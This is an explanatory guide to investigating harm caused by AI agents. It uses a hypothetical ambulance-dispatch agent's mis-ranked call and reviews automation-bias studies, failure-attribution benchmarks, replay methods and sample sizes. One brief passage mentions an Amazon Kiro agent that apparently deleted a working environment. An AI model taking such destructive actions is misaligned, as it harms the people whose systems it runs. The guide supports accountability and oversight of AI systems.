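For the ambulance call, the service can mix the recording with a dozen others and play them to ten dispatchers who don't know the outcome or what the agent proposed. If seven rank the call high, the estimate is 70%. With only ten dispatchers, the true share could plausibly be from 35% to 93%, which puts the chance of contribution between 0.10 and 0.27. Dispatchers from a neighbouring service would be better, since the service's own staff will have heard about the death. The service can also look up how dispatchers ranked similar calls before it installed the agent.

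Past override rates are quick to pull from the logs, but they don't show how well people caught the AI's errors. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode only about 39% of the wrong advice, along with about 28% of the correct advice. Override rates also don't show what people would have decided without any advice.

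The closest evidence is a randomised trial by Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. When several low-priority patients in two Swedish regions were waiting for one ambulance, a tool identified the one at highest risk. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to that patient in 80.9% of cases when they could see the tool's choice, and in 54.0% when they could not.

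The formula for the probability of necessity works here too. When a dispatcher followed the tool, the chance that they would have picked a different patient without seeing its choice was 1 − 54.0/80.9, or about one in three. Using one in three instead of 70% would halve the ambulance estimate to about 0.10. That is probably too low for a wrong proposal, because a competent dispatcher working alone would be less likely to make the same mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) also rate the trial's risk of bias as high, and they found only one other randomised trial of AI in emergency dispatch.

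Studies of wrong advice give very different numbers:

- Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People whose own first answer was right kept it 80% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed.
- *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online crowd workers on judgements about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the crowd workers 75.5%. People without AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions.
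- Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment with 27 radiologists. When the suggested category was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, and it was wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be.

Part of the difference may come from whether people formed their own view first. So it matters whether "low" appeared on the dispatcher's screen before the caller had finished describing the symptoms, because the dispatcher may then never have formed an independent opinion.

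Long use of an AI system can also change what people do without it. Sánchez describes four Polish endoscopy centres where doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before AI was in routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so something else may explain the drop. If the effect is real, "the dispatcher alone" could mean a dispatcher who has relied on the agent for two years and loses it for one night, or one who never had it. The dispatcher who never had it might have ranked the call high more often.

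### When the system failed to prevent the harm

Suppose instead that the agent was supposed to raise an alarm and stayed silent. The harm may then have been more likely than with no AI, even though there would have been no alarm either way, because people who expect an alarm may look less carefully. Sánchez reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined the same images with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

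The readers therefore missed about 61% of these cancers with the AI and 29% without it, a relative risk of 2.1. If these figures hold up, when both the reader and the AI miss a cancer, it is slightly more likely than not that the reader would have caught it alone. The figures come from 60 examinations chosen to include many AI errors, so they justify investigating a system that flagged nothing but support little beyond that.

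If an AI system failed to raise an alarm, whether a working alarm would have prevented the harm depends on whether anyone would have acted on it. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when the software suppressed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

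Even though that difference is small, a missing alert could matter in a call that went wrong. Dispatchers missed 9.5% of arrests without the alert and 6.9% with it. If the difference is real, an alert would have helped dispatchers recognize about 27% of the arrests they missed without one.

This reasoning needs a limit, because almost any system could have prevented almost any harm if someone had designed it differently. The ambulance's navigation software did not warn the crew about the patient's allergy, but nobody expected it to. A failure to prevent harm is worth investigating when the system was meant to prevent it, or when people had come to rely on the system to do so.

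### Harms that appear only in totals

Some AI systems do harm that nobody can trace to a particular victim. Hoffmann describes ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system that the Chicago police began using in 2016. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, and an evaluation found that officers then took longer to reach 911 callers and were less likely to make an arrest. A caller who waited too long can't show that the officer would have come sooner without ShotSpotter.

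Suppose that slower responses like these raise the number of deaths in a city from 100 a year to 110. The relative risk is 1.1, so the probability of necessity for each death is about 9%. None of the 110 families could pass a 50% test, even though the system caused about ten of the deaths. An investigator who reviewed the deaths one at a time could correctly conclude in every case that the system probably did not cause the death. For this kind of harm, it is more useful to estimate the total number of deaths the system caused, by comparing periods or districts with and without it.

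The ambulance service should make the same comparison for its agent, by checking whether deaths among similar callers rose after the agent was installed. This takes months of calls, so it can't inform the first answer. Even if deaths fell, the agent could still have contributed to Friday's death. If it saves 30 callers a year but leads to the deaths of five others who would have lived without it, total deaths still fall by 25.

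## Find the failing step by reading the trace

If the agent should have ranked the call high, at least one of its steps went wrong, and the trace is the quickest place to look. A person can read the ambulance agent's run in minutes because it has only a few steps. An agent that writes software or researches a question on the web may take dozens of steps, and several agents may share the work. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can read a trace and name the step at fault, a task called *failure attribution*. In tests from autumn 2026, the best models picked the same step as human experts in about half of short runs and a little over a third of long ones.

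### Why an agent's mistake is hard to see

A reviewer can often judge a chatbot's answer with little more than the question. But an agent's last step depends on its earlier ones, so an early mistake may become visible only at the end. An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently. The ambulance agent, for example, displayed its incorrect "low" ranking in the same format as a correct one.

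Later steps can also look worse than the step that caused the failure, because they build on its mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this "downstream contamination". A reader who looks for the most obviously wrong step will tend to pick one that came after the original mistake.

When several agents work together, an error can enter as one hands its work to the next. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. Code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair went into the final answer. If the code had returned Quincy, that agent would have written the same thing, but it would have been copying a mistake instead of making one. To tell the two cases apart, a reader has to compare what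 each agent received with what it passed on. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that in longer exchanges, a single invented fact or misrouted message can spread through later rounds until it hides the original cause.

Many systems also include a step that checks earlier work. If the checker misses an error, the failing step could be either the one that made the error or the check itself.

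### Two definitions of the decisive step

Researchers call the step they blame for a failure the *decisive step*, and they define it in two main ways:

- The earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. Everything before the error stays the same, and everything after it unfolds from the correction. Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, uses this definition.
- The point where recovery became impossible, which is the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use this definition for their benchmark, TraceElephant.

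Suppose the ambulance agent's run had four steps, including a check for words that make no sense. "Saving the run" here means getting the agent to propose "high", whether or not that would have saved the caller.

| Step | What happened | Would correcting it have saved the run? | Could the run still recover afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transcription | "It's his chest" became "it's his test" | Yes | Yes, at the check |
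| 2. Check for unclear words | The agent accepted the sentence without asking the dispatcher to confirm it | Yes | No |
| 3. Protocol search | The agent fetched the protocol for minor complaints | Yes | No |
| 4. Ranking | The agent proposed "low" | Yes | No |

The failing step is the transcription under the first definition and the check under the second. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to catch it. They blame the verifier because the run was recoverable until that point.

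Correcting any of the four steps would have prevented the failure, so the first definition selects the transcription only because it came first. When several steps qualify, *DeFA* (2026) instead compares how directly each one explains the failure. In its worked example, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. The method selects step 16, as did the human experts.

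Read literally, "every feasible continuation" in the second definition includes lucky ones, such as the ranking step happening to question the word "test". Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking which later step was explicitly responsible for catching the mistake. That works well enough inside software, but it becomes risky when a person does the checking. If the supplier's manual requires dispatchers to review every proposal, the run stayed recoverable until the dispatcher clicked "accept", and the decisive step is no longer in the software. A company could choose this definition to get that result.

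Both definitions also fit badly when the failure is an omission. If the agent should have asked whether the caller was short of breath but didn't, no step in the trace contains a wrong action. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) handles omissions by labelling the point where the agent gave up. For the ambulance agent, that would be when it ranked the call without asking.

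Anyone who names a decisive step should therefore say which definition they used. The choice of definition matters less to the software company's engineers, because the company probably has to fix both the transcription and the check.

### The first benchmark and its missing inputs

Who&When, which appeared in 2025, contains 184 failed runs. Of these, 58 are long runs by Magentic-One, a system with a fixed team of agents, and 126 are shorter runs by teams that a program assembled (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*). The agents worked on general assistant tasks that call for web searches and several steps of reasoning. Human experts agreed on one responsible agent and one decisive step for each run, and a model scores only if it names exactly those.

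Models did poorly in early tests. Chen and colleagues report that a model given the whole log at once named the right agent in slightly more than half of the runs but the right step in only about 13%. In the shorter runs, which average nine steps, models prompted in the three original ways found the step 16% to 18% of the time, below the 19% that Liao and colleagues give for random guessing.

Part of the problem was that the logs in Who&When record what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the runs, a developer could not reliably identify the failing step from such a log. With only the outputs from the ambulance call, a reader would see a protocol search followed by "low", but could not tell whether the ranking step ignored the word "chest" or never received it.

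TraceElephant includes the missing material. Chen and colleagues collected 380 runs, 220 of them failures, from three agent systems. They recorded the full input and output of every step, along with the tool logs, the agents' instructions and the design of the system. Experts labelled the failures independently, then settled uncertain cases together. Agreement between their independent labels was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the failing step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

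The best method that only read the trace used a language model that could search it and look up individual steps. It named the right agent in 65.9% of failed runs and the right step in 30.3%. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record to see what mattered:

| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No task description, agent instructions or system design | 57% | 23% |
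| No inputs to the steps | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Losing the inputs from the trace hindered the search most, and it made the failing step much harder to find, with a smaller effect on finding the agent responsible. The ambulance service should therefore press its supplier hardest for the inputs.

The main scores also depend on giving the model the correct answer to the task. Without it, the scores fell to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step. The service can supply something close to that answer on the first evening by having a clinician listen to the recording and say how urgent the call was.

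Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs. The model found the decisive step 8% of the time when it fell in the first third of the run, and 52% of the time when it fell in the last third. This matters because most of that system's failures began early, often in the initial planning.

### The best scores in autumn 2026

Newer models and better methods have raised the scores a good deal. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models by giving them runs from Who&When and simply asking each for the failing step. Liao and colleagues and Guo and colleagues built more elaborate methods around a single model. The table shows how often each model or method found the right step.

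| Reader | Short runs | Long runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% | Liao and colleagues |
| 2025 method, whole log at once | 16% | 5% | Liao and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | Zheng and colleagues |
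| Error-propagation method with GPT-4o | 50% | 33% | Liao and colleagues |
| BLADE with the decision model Jev | 54% | 31% | Guo and colleagues |

Small differences in the table mean little. The long-run scores from Zheng and colleagues are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of 28 runs. If so, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by a single run. But scores have risen a lot since 2025, and newer models may well do better.

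GPT-4o is an old model, so its result suggests that how a model reads the trace matters a lot. The method from Liao and colleagues starts at the visible symptom, here the word "low", and works backwards to find which earlier steps supplied the information for it. It then goes forwards through those steps and notes where an error entered, where later steps passed it on and whether anything corrected it. A separate pass looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. These passes leave at most four candidates for the failing step, and for each one the model considers, without testing it, whether a small repair would have made the run succeed. A human investigator could follow the same procedure by hand.

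*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports an even larger gain from structure. On a different set of failures, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 found the failing step in 2% to 4% of cases when they read the trace unaided, and in 28% to 31% with a method that organised the trace first.

Models are still much better at naming the responsible agent than at finding the failing step. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5 picked the right agent in 82% of the long runs but the right step in only 36%. Knowing the component is already useful on the first evening. If speech recognition is the likely cause, the software company knows whose engineers to call and which records to preserve first.

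### Mistakes that researchers planted

Expert labels are opinions about what would have happened. *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from 2026, avoids this problem by creating failures on purpose. The researchers take a successful run, replay it exactly up to a chosen step, insert an error there and let it fail. They made 12,326 failed runs this way, so they know where each one went wrong.

Models find planted errors far more easily than natural ones. In Magentic-One, BLADE, the method from Guo and colleagues, identified the right step in 80.9% of planted failures but only 31.0% of natural ones. Run length explains some of the gap, since accuracy on planted failures fell to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps.

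Planted errors may also be recognisable as planted. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested a simple classifier that uses only the words in the current turn. It was 45.7 percentage points more accurate on planted failures than on natural ones, which suggests that it had partly learned what a planted error looks like. Other data from a run can also reveal the planted step. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs that Guo and colleagues used, an internal ledger differed from the log only at that step, and they removed the ledger before testing.

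A supplier that advertises 80% accuracy for its trace-reading tool should say whether it tested the tool on planted errors or natural ones. The error in the ambulance call occurred naturally, so the scores on natural failures are the better guide.

### When experts defend different steps

Some of the low scores may reflect the marking scheme. A model loses the point if it names a step that a competent engineer would defend but the benchmark's experts did not choose. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often experts differ. They hired three specialists to read 289 runs and mark every step that helped cause the failure. A long run took each specialist about half an hour.

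All three specialists marked the same step in only 16.2% of cases. Two agreed on another 27.8%, and each of the remaining 56.1% of marked steps was chosen by only one specialist. The disagreements were often reasonable. One specialist might count an agent's failure to search the web first as the mistake, while another would accept an agent that started by writing code.

In and colleagues therefore stopped requiring a single right answer. They rank the steps by how many experts marked them and compare that ranking with a model's own. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most widely agreed steps are near the top of the model's list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, scoring 0.44 on long runs and 0.79 on short runs. A random list scores 0.13 on long runs and 0.31 on short ones. Pooling one answer from each of three models raised the best scores to about 0.50 and 0.82. The gains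 were largest when the models came from different developers, because repeated answers from one model tend to be similar.

The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at this task than they are. That seems partly right, since a score of 30% on exact steps understates how often a model points to a step worth checking. But 0.44 on long runs still leaves plenty of room for error, and the experts may have disagreed so much because nobody told them what to count as a cause. The TraceElephant experts agreed fairly well, but they had a stated definition and fuller records, and they chose one step per run.

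Scoring against a single answer still makes sense when researchers planted the error, because they know where it is. For natural failures, it is more honest to give a ranked list of possible failing steps, with reasons. In the ambulance run, one engineer could justifiably blame the transcription and another the check.

### A shortlist for the first evening

A list of two or three suspect steps can save an investigator hours of reading in a long trace. To get a good list, the investigator should give the full trace, including the inputs, to several models from different developers and ask each more than once which steps look wrong. The steps the models name most often go at the top of the list. Someone then checks each step on the list against an independent record, such as a call recording.

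The investigator should also mix in some traces of calls that went well, without telling the models which are which. If a model finds a "decisive error" in most of the service's uneventful calls, the error it reports in the fatal one is very weak evidence. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested several models on 47 failed runs and 10 successful ones. Two versions of GPT-6 flagged a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs. GPT-5.5 and o3 found no mistake in 11 and 13 of the failed runs, respectively. Two other readers, one of them human, each flagged at most one of the successful runs.

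Agreement between models also needs careful interpretation. The two GPT-6 versions gave identical answers on 52 of the 57 runs, so they count as roughly one source of evidence. Three models of different lineages picked the same step in only 3 runs. GPT-5.5 was often inconsistent, giving the same answer three times in a row for only 6 of 20 runs.

Even complete agreement on the shortlist does not establish cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that labeling a finished trace cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. They cite an earlier study in which failures to verify work were also common in runs that succeeded. A missed check in the ambulance trace might likewise appear in hundreds of calls that ended well.

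*Executable Prefix Values* tested some of the labels by continuing runs from the labeled steps. The agent's chance of success did not drop at 9 of 12 steps that a model had blamed, or at 5 of 10 steps that a person had blamed, so replacing the model with a human expert does not solve the problem. Until someone has tested the suspect steps, the software company should not write that any of them caused the wrong ranking.

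These benchmarks also cover only failures at tasks with a clear definition of success, such as answering a question or fixing a bug, and none of those failures hurt anyone. An agent can complete its task and still injure someone, for instance by correctly following a dangerous protocol. A model that searches such a trace for a failing step will either find nothing or blame a harmless step. For the ambulance call, a clinician has to confirm that "low" was the wrong ranking before a model looks for the step that caused it.

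## Re-run the steps to test the cause

Investigators can rerun the events that led to a software failure, unlike those that led to a car crash. In a *replay*, they restore the agent to the moment before a suspect step, change only that step, let the agent continue, and see whether the outcome changes.

In the ambulance case, the recording suggests that the agent transcribed "chest" as "test". The software company can give a copy of the agent the correct sentence, let it search for a protocol and rank the call again, then repeat the process with the wrong sentence. If the copy mostly proposes "low" with "test" and "high" with "chest", the transcription error affected the ranking. The replay can't show whether the ranking contributed to the harm, because it leaves out the dispatcher, the traffic and the illness. Working on a copy leaves the installed system unchanged, so it should not breach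 the EU's limits on investigations that alter the evidence.

### Five ways to change a step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) defines five operations an investigator can perform on a step. After each operation, the agent makes all its later decisions again.

| Operation | What changes | In the ambulance run |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the action | The same model decides again from the same input | The agent ranks the call a second time |
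| Force an action | The investigator dictates what the agent does | The agent asks the dispatcher to confirm "test" |
| Force an observation | The investigator replaces what a tool returned | The search returns the chest-pain protocol |
| Alter the context | The investigator edits the history the model sees | The supplier's instruction to rank by the first symptom disappears |
| Alter the policy | A different model takes over from that step | The previous version of the language model ranks the call |

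Resampling measures how much the outcome depended on chance at that step. It needs no theory of what the agent should have done, which makes it a good way to scan a long run. But it can miss a decisive step that always comes out the same. If the speech software outputs "test" every time it processes this recording, resampling the transcription changes nothing, even if the wrong word caused everything that followed. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) therefore recommends checking how often the action changed before interpreting a result of zero. If it never changed, the investigator has to replace it with the correct version instead.

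Changing the policy helps separate the software company's faults from the model supplier's. If the previous model version ranks the same call "high" from the same inputs, a model update is a likely cause.

### Compare with an unchanged re-run

Agents often succeed on a second attempt without any help, so a corrected run that succeeds proves little on its own. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this with what it calls a placebo: restore the run to the same point, repeat the agent's original action, and let the run continue. A correction's effect is its success rate minus the placebo's.

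They tested this on 62 failed runs in a simulated shop's back office, with five continuations each for the correction and the placebo. When the placebo repeated the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, they could have credited those successes to a useless correction.

In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. All five continuations succeeded with a corrected email, compared with one of five with the original. Another proposed repair changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. All five continuations with the changed refund failed, but three of five succeeded when the agent repeated its original refund, so the change apparently made things worse.

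In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) use a looser test. They try three replacements for a step and hold the step responsible if any of them makes the run succeed. Suppose an agent has a 27.7% chance of recovering on its own. Three replacements that had no effect would then still produce at least one success 62% of the time (1 − 0.723³), and a harmless step would be identified as the cause. On three of their four benchmarks, they also had a model predict the outcome instead of executing the steps. This method may be good enough for finding repairs to train on, which is one of their aims, but it provides weak evidence about the cause of an injury.

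Re-running the whole task from the start is an even weaker test. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings. For 39 of them, at least one repeat failed. They also tried to reproduce 536 failures. Full re-runs produced the same failure 68% of the time, and replaying the recorded steps up to the suspect step raised that to 81%. The gain was largest in long runs, where more of the history could stay fixed.

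A re-run can also reach the right answer while the fault remains. One task in that study asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the agent never found the weather records. On a full re-run it still had no records but guessed 30% from general patterns, and the benchmark accepted that. The ambulance agent could likewise propose "high" because it misheard some other word. Someone should read a few of the new traces as well as count their outcomes.

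Even a well-controlled replay doesn't identify where a failure began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Correcting either step would fix the outcome. The ambulance run could likewise be fixed at any of its four steps, so investigators still have to choose between the two definitions of the decisive step.

### A chain where the answer is known

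Mahale constructed a four-step example to see whether replay methods find the right step, but did not test a live system. The planned experiment needed a real regulated system, which was not available.

Each step in the chain produces a 0 or a 1. It helps to think of a 1 as a mistake and the outcome as a harm score between 0 and 1.

- Step 0 is a coin toss that affects nothing.
- Step 1, the retrieval, is a coin toss that matters.
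- Step 2 is another coin toss that affects nothing.
- Step 3 carries out the decision. It copies step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite.

Harm = 0.5 × step 1 + 0.5 × step 3

In the recorded run, the steps came out as 0, 1, 1, 1, so the harm was 1. The investigator then resamples each step and compares the average harm with the recorded value of 1.

Suppose every step after the resampled one is also resampled. When step 1 is resampled, it is 0 half the time, and step 3 usually follows it, so the harm averages 0.5 and the effect is −0.50. Resampling step 0 should not change the harm, but step 1 is then resampled too, so the harm again averages 0.5. Step 0 therefore gets exactly the same score as the decisive step 1, and Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain.

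Alternatively, each later step can reuse the random draw it made in the recorded run. Resampling step 0 then leaves everything else as it was, so its effect is zero.

| Effect of resampling | Step 0 (no role) | Step 1 (the retrieval) | Step 2 (no role) | Step 3 (carries out the decision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later steps decide afresh | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Original randomness kept | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.05 |
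| Direct part | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Mediated part | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The −0.05 comes from step 1 staying at 1 when the investigator resamples a later step. A resampled step 3 copies step 1 nine times in ten, and the harm averages 0.95.

The last two rows split the effect with the original randomness into direct and mediated parts. The *direct* effect is what remains when the investigator holds every later step at its recorded value. With step 3 held at 1, resampling step 1 gives a harm of 0.5 or 1, which averages 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The other −0.25 is *mediated*, meaning it came from changing what step 3 did. In the ambulance run, the word "test" could have had both effects. The ranking step may have processed the word directly and detected nothing urgent, and the word may also have sent the search to the wrong protocol. If most of the effect went through the search,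 fixing the search would prevent most such failures.

This split has two weaknesses. First, holding step 3 at 1 when step 1 changes to 0 creates a combination that the chain would produce only one time in ten, so the estimate describes an unusual run. Second, the two routes can have opposite effects, as when a retrieved document might directly support approving a loan but also trigger an objection at a later check. In Mahale's variation on the chain, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, for a total of +0.30. The mediated "share" is then 133%, which makes no sense as a share, so it is clearer to report the two effects separately, with their signs.

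### When the decisive step scores zero

Keeping the original randomness can also hide a cause. In about one run in ten, step 3 does the opposite of step 1, so one is 1, the other is 0, and the harm is 0.5. If the investigator changes step 1 and keeps the randomness, step 3 flips too and the harm stays at 0.5. Step 1, the decisive step, therefore scores exactly zero, like the two steps that do nothing, although its direct effect is 0.25 in size. More re-runs would not help, because the direct effect and the effect through step 3 cancel exactly.

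The two routes cancel exactly only when they carry equal weight. When Mahale tried five other weightings, the exact zeros disappeared. Routes in real systems will rarely be weighted equally, but partial cancellation could still make an important step look minor. A zero in one run is therefore not enough to rule out a step as a cause.

Shah had already noticed that resampling an early step also redraws the later ones. To deal with this, Shah proposed blaming the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero, which is the last point where deciding again could have rescued the run. Mahale applied this rule to 60 runs of the chain and got step 3 every time. Choosing the step with the largest effect under the original randomness instead gave step 1 in 52 of the 60 runs.

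Both rules are sound, but Shah's finds where the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale's finds the step whose own decision accounted for the difference in outcome. In the ambulance run, Shah's rule might pick out the ranking and Mahale's the transcription. A report that names either step without explaining which rule was used and what it identifies could mislead readers about who has to fix what.

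The placebo avoids much of this trouble. In Mahale's chain, this means comparing runs that force a step to the opposite value with runs that force it to its recorded value, with later steps redrawn in both. The redrawing affects both sets of runs equally, so it cancels out. Steps 0 and 2 score zero, and step 3 scores −0.50. Step 1 scores −0.90, because the harm averages 0.05 when step 1 is 0 and 0.95 when it is 1.

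This comparison doesn't need the original randomness, which a company that rents its model will rarely have. But it shows what usually happens from that point on, not what would have happened in this particular run. In the one run in ten where the routes cancel, it would still attribute a large effect to the retrieval. That seems acceptable for a first answer, and the usual outcome is also what matters for the next caller.

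Even with the original random numbers, a language model's output would be hard to keep the same if its input changed. A small change in the input shifts the probabilities of the next word, so the same random number may select a different word. In simulations where the two sets of probabilities differed by 18%, Mahale found that the best possible matching method chose the same word 82% of the time. Reusing the random number produced the same word between less than 1% and 63% of the time, depending on the size of the vocabulary and how concentrated the probabilities were.

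### When two steps fail only together

All these tests change one step at a time, which can mislead when a failure needs two mistakes. The ambulance agent's transcript was wrong, and the check for unclear words failed to catch the error. Correcting either mistake might have prevented the harm, so each looks fully responsible when tested alone, and their shares of responsibility add up to more than 100%.

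Shah divides the blame with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for sharing credit among players. It averages how much each step's mistake adds to the chance of failure, over every order in which the steps could have gone wrong. Suppose the transcription and the check each fail in 30% of re-runs. Re-running both steps gives a 9% chance that the whole run fails (0.3 × 0.3). Keeping one recorded mistake and re-running the other step raises that to 30%, and keeping both mistakes raises it to 100%. The transcription's mistake adds 21 percentage points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, an average of 45.5. The check's mistake has the same average, so together they account for the full 91-point rise from 9% to 100%.

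On a simulated failure with this structure, Shah's software estimated 44 and 45 points for the two steps and almost nothing for a third that had no part in it. Shah also tested only simulated failures with known answers and used imitation tools. The method needs many more runs than testing single steps, so on the first day, correcting both steps together and each one alone is probably enough.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

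A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words. The same prompt often gives different answers even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable word and so should give the same answer every time.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how busy the server is. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The order matters because computers round as they go. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A much smaller difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word.

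In 2025 the lab sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers, as Mahale recounts. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words) and first differed at the 103rd. When the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the calculation, all 1,000 answers matched. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to SGLang, an open-source program for running models.

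A company that runs its own model can therefore often repeat a run exactly if it keeps the same chips and software versions, but a customer of a hosted model usually can't. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, none of four comparable calls gave the same output. All 34 calls did on a server they controlled. The sample is tiny, but the ambulance company rents its model, so it should expect the same problem. It can still compare how often the copy proposes "low" with and without the change.

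### When a restored copy is subtly wrong

A re-run also has to restore the agent's surroundings, including its files, databases and tools. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took 24 saved states from a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies of a state always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

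The saved states were identical down to the last byte, but they omitted the program's position in the sequence of random numbers it used to decide which tool calls would fail, so all five copies restarted from the same wrong position. Saving the position removed every difference.

Anyone restoring a run should therefore compare the copy with the original run, since copies can match each other and still share the same error. It is unclear how much this matters for finding causes, because the experiment had no language model making decisions and the final grade did not change in any of the 24 states.

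In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tried to reproduce 71 archived failures in a simulated world of phone apps. With the recorded settings, 42 matched on every check. When they reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches under the recorded settings were trivial, such as a different expiry time for a login. But in four cases, the database held different data even though the printed output and the final grade matched.

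A copy that passes every check can still behave differently later. Liu and Lu ran the same additional program on two reconstructions of one run that matched in output, database and grade. One could create a playlist, but the other was refused because their login credentials differed, which the checks had not covered. An investigator who changes a step and continues from an imperfect copy could mistake such a difference for the effect of the change.

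### Tools with real effects and a world that has moved on

An agent that issues refunds may issue them again when it is re-run. Mahale proposes that replay software block any tool with unsafe effects and log that it did so. An investigator can instead give the agent the tool's original reply, but Luan and colleagues point out that this doesn't recreate what the tool did. If the agent created a customer record at step 4, replaying the message "record created" doesn't create the record that step 9 needs. The investigator then also needs an isolated copy of the database.

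The dispatch agent's steps are easy to re-run because it only listens, searches and proposes. The Kiro outage at Amazon would be hard to re-run because the agent might delete a working environment again. Engineers would have to build an imitation environment for the test, and the agent might behave differently there.

The outside world also changes between the incident and the replay. In one of the failures that Luan and colleagues replayed, Wikipedia had originally sent the agent a normal reply, but it rejected the request during the replay because it had received too many. The ambulance company has a worse problem if it refreshed its protocol library on Saturday. On Monday the copy would fetch the new protocol and might propose "high", which would look like evidence that the agent had been working all along. The company has to use the edition it saved on Friday night.

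### How many re-runs are enough

Suppose the agent proposes "low" in 50% of unchanged re-runs and in 10% of corrected ones. The number of runs needed on each side to detect that difference is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp use the same two numbers to plan an experiment. Here the formula gives 7.84 × 0.34 / 0.16 = 16.7, so 17 runs on each side.

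Smaller differences need far more:

| Failure rate unchanged | Failure rate corrected | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 17 |
| 50% | 30% | 91 |
| 50% | 40% | 385 |

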